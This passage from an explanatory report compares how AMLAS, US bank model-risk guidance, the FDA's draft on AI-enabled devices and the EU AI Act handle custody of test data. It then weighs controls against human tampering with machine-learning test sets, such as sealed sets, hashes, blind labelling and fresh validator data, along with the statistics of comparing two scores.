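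The value of independent validation therefore depends on who holds the test data and who may collect more of it. Four sets of rules differ on these points.

### AMLAS: test data that the developers never see

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, is a voluntary method for building safety arguments about systems such as self-driving cars and diagnostic tools. Developers who follow it work with three separate sets of data:

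1. They build candidate models with the development data.
2. They compare the candidates on the internal test data, as often as they like.
3. When they consider a model fit for release, verifiers test it on the verification data, which the developers have never seen.

The secrecy is meant to stop developers from fixing only the specific cases they know a model fails. If a pedestrian detector misses a cyclist in one foggy picture, adding that picture to the training data may correct that error without making the detector any better at detecting other cyclists in fog.

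The argument for the finished model begins with the claim that it meets a particular safety requirement. One supporting claim, backed by the test results, is that the model met the requirement on the verification data. Another is that the verifiers worked independently of the developers. The evidence for this is a verification log, which must record how the verifiers kept the data from the developers. A reviewer can then question both the score and the reasons for believing it.

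However, the log's author may work for the company that built the model. Under AMLAS, independence should be proportionate to how critical the model is. It can mean data from different hospitals, a different team or a different organisation, so another team at the same company might be independent enough for a low-risk model.

The verifiers may collect new data when the existing tests don't show whether a requirement is met. In one example, a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance is safe under all but three of the tested conditions, and the verifiers may need to test more cases close to those three. The stages on data, learning and verification cover data leaks to developers, labelling errors and unrepresentative samples, but not deliberate changes to the test set. Adversarial behaviour comes up only later, as a possible source of bad inputs to a model in service.

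A score on AMLAS verification data can also mislead people who don't know what the data is for. The verifiers are supposed to look for realistic conditions that might make the model fail, such as a combination of fog, ice and a car approaching on the wrong side of the road. A sound model might get 97% of ordinary scenes right and only 80% of these. Someone who compared the 80% with a pass mark meant for ordinary driving would wrongly fail the model, even though nobody had tampered with the data.

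### Banks: comparing predictions with what happened

US bank regulators issued guidance on testing models, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. The new guidance covers the models that banks use for purposes such as lending.

The regulators recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to stay objective and senior enough to get a model changed. The 2011 guidance said that validators should generally have no stake in whether a model passes. The new, looser version still advises banks to watch for conflicts of interest between model builders and validators, but states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure.

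The best protection in this guidance against a rigged test is outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares a model's outputs with real events. If a vendor's model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank can see the difference in its own loan records, whatever the vendor did to its test set. But loans can take years to default, so the warning may come late. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so outcomes analysis can miss a model that turns away good customers.

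Vendors often keep their code and data secret. The regulators still consider it good practice for banks to validate vendors' models, using their own staff or outsiders, and to find out what data the vendors used to develop them. The regulators don't specify who should hold the test data or whether validators should collect their own, and they don't mention tampering.

Examiners can't enforce the guidance either. They won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to the OCC's notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC and the other two agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

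### Medical devices: separate hospitals and blinded labels

In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on what companies should include when they apply to it to sell medical devices containing AI in the United States. The guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, makes detailed recommendations on test data.

The company should describe how it keeps test data away from its developers. In general, the test data should also come from different clinical sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that three or more sites in different parts of the country may be appropriate. Using different sites helps catch models that have learned the wrong thing. For example, if one scanner produced all the images of diseased patients, a model may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. It would then score well on images from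 the same hospital but poorly on images from elsewhere.

Clinicians who decide the correct diagnoses should not see the device's output, and each annotator should work without knowing what the others decided. The company should set its criteria for success before the study. It should also account for every patient enrolled, which would make it harder to leave out awkward cases.

The FDA also wants to know which version of the model the company tested, so its reviewers can tell whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the test data.

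All of this leaves the test data with the company, which collects the cases and reports the results. Of the four, this guidance comes closest to covering tampering. The company should describe how it stores both training and test data securely, and the draft defines data poisoning broadly enough to include false data in a test set. But the cybersecurity section is about attackers who threaten the company's data and doesn't cover an applicant that falsifies its own data.

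The draft is not binding. According to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device centre has said the agency plans a final version, and an FDA list of planned guidance puts it on the "B-list", the lower of two priority levels. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

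A narrower document, already final, covers change control plans, which let a company get advance approval for specific future updates to its model. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the December 2024 version set expectations for how independent test data should be. Another firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), lists sequestered test sets from several sites among the features of a compliant plan under the August 2025 version.

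### The EU AI Act: legal duties on test data

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for the test data of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 10, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also manage how they collect and label the data. If a spam filter counted as high-risk, a provider that knowingly tested it with 50 false labels would breach Article 10.

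Article 15, on accuracy and security, requires providers to protect their systems against "unauthorised third parties", with measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial inputs, among other attacks. It does not list manipulated test data. A provider editing its own test set can hardly be called an unauthorised third party, so Article 10 is more useful against that kind of cheating. A provider can also face a fine under Article 99 for giving misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or an outside assessor.

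Under Annex VII, the outside assessor, called a notified body, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its work requires it, remotely if necessary. It can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the assessor must carry out adequate tests itself. The Annex doesn't require those tests to use new cases, but an assessor who distrusts the old ones would have good reason to collect some.

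Few systems will go through this procedure, because Annex VII applies mainly to certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. For most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In Illinois, annual audits are due to begin in 2028. If the audited companies supply the test data, the audits will have the same weakness as the validator's certificate for the spam filter.

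| | Who holds the test data | Who may collect new cases | Deliberate changes to test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Verifiers, who may work for the same company as the developers | The verifiers | Not discussed |
| US bank guidance | Not specified | Not specified, but the bank can observe real outcomes | Not mentioned |
| FDA draft | The company, away from its developers | The company | Covered by implication, if the attacker is an outsider |
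| EU AI Act | The provider, with access for a notified body if there is one | The provider, or a notified body doing its own tests | Not named, unlike poisoned training data |

AMLAS and the FDA focus mainly on hiding test data from developers, which prevents contamination but doesn't stop whoever holds the data from changing it. None of the four requires an outsider to collect fresh cases for every model. They also don't require the provider to commit cryptographically to its model before anyone draws the test data, although AMLAS has a similar order of events.

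### What each control catches

A sealed test set is one that the developers can't see until they have finished the model, so a public benchmark can't be sealed. Sealing stops developers from training on the answers or adjusting the model until it passes. It doesn't prevent wrong labels or badly chosen cases, and it gives no protection against the person who holds the key. A sealed set also can't be reused many times. Developers learn little from a bare "fail", but if they receive a list of the cases that the model got wrong, they know what to memorise before the next attempt.

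A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one label in the file produces a different string. If the validator records the hash in March and gets the same string from the file in June, she can be confident that nobody has edited the file since March. She still doesn't know whether the file was right in March, because the hashes will match even if the provider changed 50 labels or deleted 53 emails in February. They will also match if someone has copied the file and trained a model on it, because copying a file doesn't change it.

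Anyone who can replace both the test file and its recorded hash can make them match, so a third party should hold the hash. For a medical study, the best time to hash each record is when the hospital creates it, before the company can edit it.

Custody records show who held the data, who opened it and what they changed. They can show that a developer opened the test file a week before the model's score jumped, or that 1,053 cases arrived and only 1,000 reached the test. The logs that AMLAS requires and the accounting for patients in the FDA draft provide part of this information. But custody records are only as reliable as the people and computers that write them. They also won't show that someone photographed the screen, or that an employee authorized to open the file told a colleague what was in it.

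Separate labelling means that several people label each case without seeing one another's answers or the model's. Suppose three annotators label emails by majority vote and each makes independent mistakes on 5% of them. The majority will be wrong about 0.7% of the time. Now suppose the provider bribes one annotator to give the weak filter's answer on the 100 emails it gets wrong. The false label wins only if at least one of the two honest annotators also makes a mistake, which happens about 10% of the time. The provider therefore gains about 10 of the 50 false labels it needs, though it would get all 50 by bribing two annotators.

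Separate labelling doesn't help when every annotator makes the same mistake, perhaps because the provider wrote misleading instructions. The way annotators settle disagreements can also change a model's score. AMLAS cites a study of eye scans in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. A provider that chose between the two methods after seeing the results could easily improve its score.

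The remaining control is a second test set that the validator collects and labels herself. Altered images, false labels, missing cases and leaked answers in the provider's data don't affect this set, so tampering with the provider's data becomes largely pointless. The second set won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is too rare to appear in her sample. Someone could also bribe the validator, or she could make mistakes.

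### When the two scores disagree

Suppose a model scores 95% on the provider's 1,000 cases and 88% on 300 that the validator collected. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, she divides it by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one pair of samples to another:

(p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12/300), or about 0.02, so the gap of 0.07 is about 3.5 standard errors. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of case, a gap this large in either direction would occur roughly once in 2,000 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 11 percentage points.

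Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, the validator's own 300 cases. If the provider had supplied 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, the gap would still be only about 3.7 standard errors. The validator would learn much more by adding cases to her own set.

So the two sets differ in some way that affects the model. The calculation does not identify the difference, and tampering is only one possible cause.

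The validator may have collected harder cases than the provider. Suppose the model gets 97% of easy cases and 77% of hard ones right. If 10% of the provider's cases are hard, the model scores 95% on the provider's test. If 45% of the validator's cases are hard, it scores 88% on the validator's. The scores differ only because the mix of cases differs, and nobody has manipulated the data. Which score better predicts the model's accuracy in use depends on what share of the cases it meets there will be hard.

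Her labels may contain more errors. On a two-class test, random errors in about 8% of them would lower a model's measured accuracy from 95% to 88%. Or the developers may have tuned the model on the provider's test set for months without anyone intending to cheat.

The validator can narrow down the cause of the gap in scores by comparing similar cases, such as easy ones with easy ones. If the gap disappears, the mix of cases explains it. She can also draw 100 cases at random from the provider's set, mix them with some of her own, and give them all to new annotators who don't know which came from where. If someone has falsified 5% of the provider's labels, the chance that the 100 drawn from the provider's set include at least one falsified label is over 99%.

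Random labelling errors mostly count against an accurate model, so five wrong labels that all favour it would be very unlikely to be random. But they wouldn't prove fraud, since the model may share its annotators' mistakes, as with the newsletters.

If the labels prove correct and the mix of cases is the same, a leak becomes more likely, and the custody records may show who had access. But an honest validator may have to report that the scores differ and that she doesn't know why. She can still decline to certify the model at 95%.

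The check is also better at exposing false passes than false fails. If the weak spam filter has a rigged score of 95%, a validator who tests it on 300 fresh emails would find a significant difference about 80% of the time. If a saboteur has pushed the sound filter just below the pass mark, the gap is only about two points, and the same test would detect it less than half the time. A company that suspects sabotage would need a larger fresh test to clear its model.

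### Cost, privacy and scarce data

The obvious objection to fresh test data is its cost. For medical images, each new case may need several specialists to label it. For self-driving cars, the number of possible situations grows very quickly as conditions are combined. AMLAS gives the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. A test with 1,000 new photographs would leave at least 15,856 of the 16,856 combinations untried.

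But the validator doesn't have to repeat the whole test. She only needs to find out whether the provider's results are believable, and a few hundred cases are often enough for that. A very small sample isn't worth the effort it saves. With 100 fresh emails instead of 300, her chance of exposing the weak filter falls from about 80% to 30%.

She could also collect fresh data for only some models, as long as providers can't predict which. If she did this for one model in five, a provider with the weak filter would have about a 16% chance of being caught. That might deter a company with a reputation to lose, but probably not one that expects to go bankrupt if its model fails.

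Privacy is a harder problem in medicine, because a hospital may be unable to give patients' records to an outsider. The validator can instead send the model to the hospital, run it there and take away only the counts of right and wrong answers. The EU's provision for remote access is similar. Running the model at the hospital protects the patients, but the validator has to trust the hospital's labels, much as in the federated learning schemes described earlier. She could use several hospitals that have no stake in the model and let a clinician at each one check a random sample of the labels.

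Test data is sometimes scarce. For example, a rare disease may produce only a few dozen new cases a year, and the developers may want all of them for training. AMLAS allows developers to create artificial cases if they justify doing so, and gives the example of rotating chest X-rays by one degree at a time to test whether a model can handle tilted images.

Rotating X-rays is a fair way to test whether a model can handle tilted images, but the copies add no new patients. Turning 100 X-rays by up to 15 degrees either way, in one-degree steps, gives 3,100 images. If a model gets 90% of them right, the usual formula gives a margin of about ±1 point. But if the model gives the same answer for every rotation of an X-ray, there are only 100 independent results, and the margin is about ±6 points.

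A small fresh test can still rule out a bad model, but it may also fail a sound one. If a model gets 59 fresh cases right out of 59, the validator can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 95%. But a sound model with 97% true accuracy would get all 59 right only about 17% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would fail most such models.

When cases are this scarce, it may be better to put the model into limited use and keep collecting results. In another AMLAS example, a hospital spends six months trying out a system for diagnosing eye disease, while clinicians make every decision themselves. Each patient in such a trial is a case the provider could not have seen in advance. The clinicians should record their own diagnosis before they look at the model's, because otherwise its mistakes may end up in the diagnoses used to score it.
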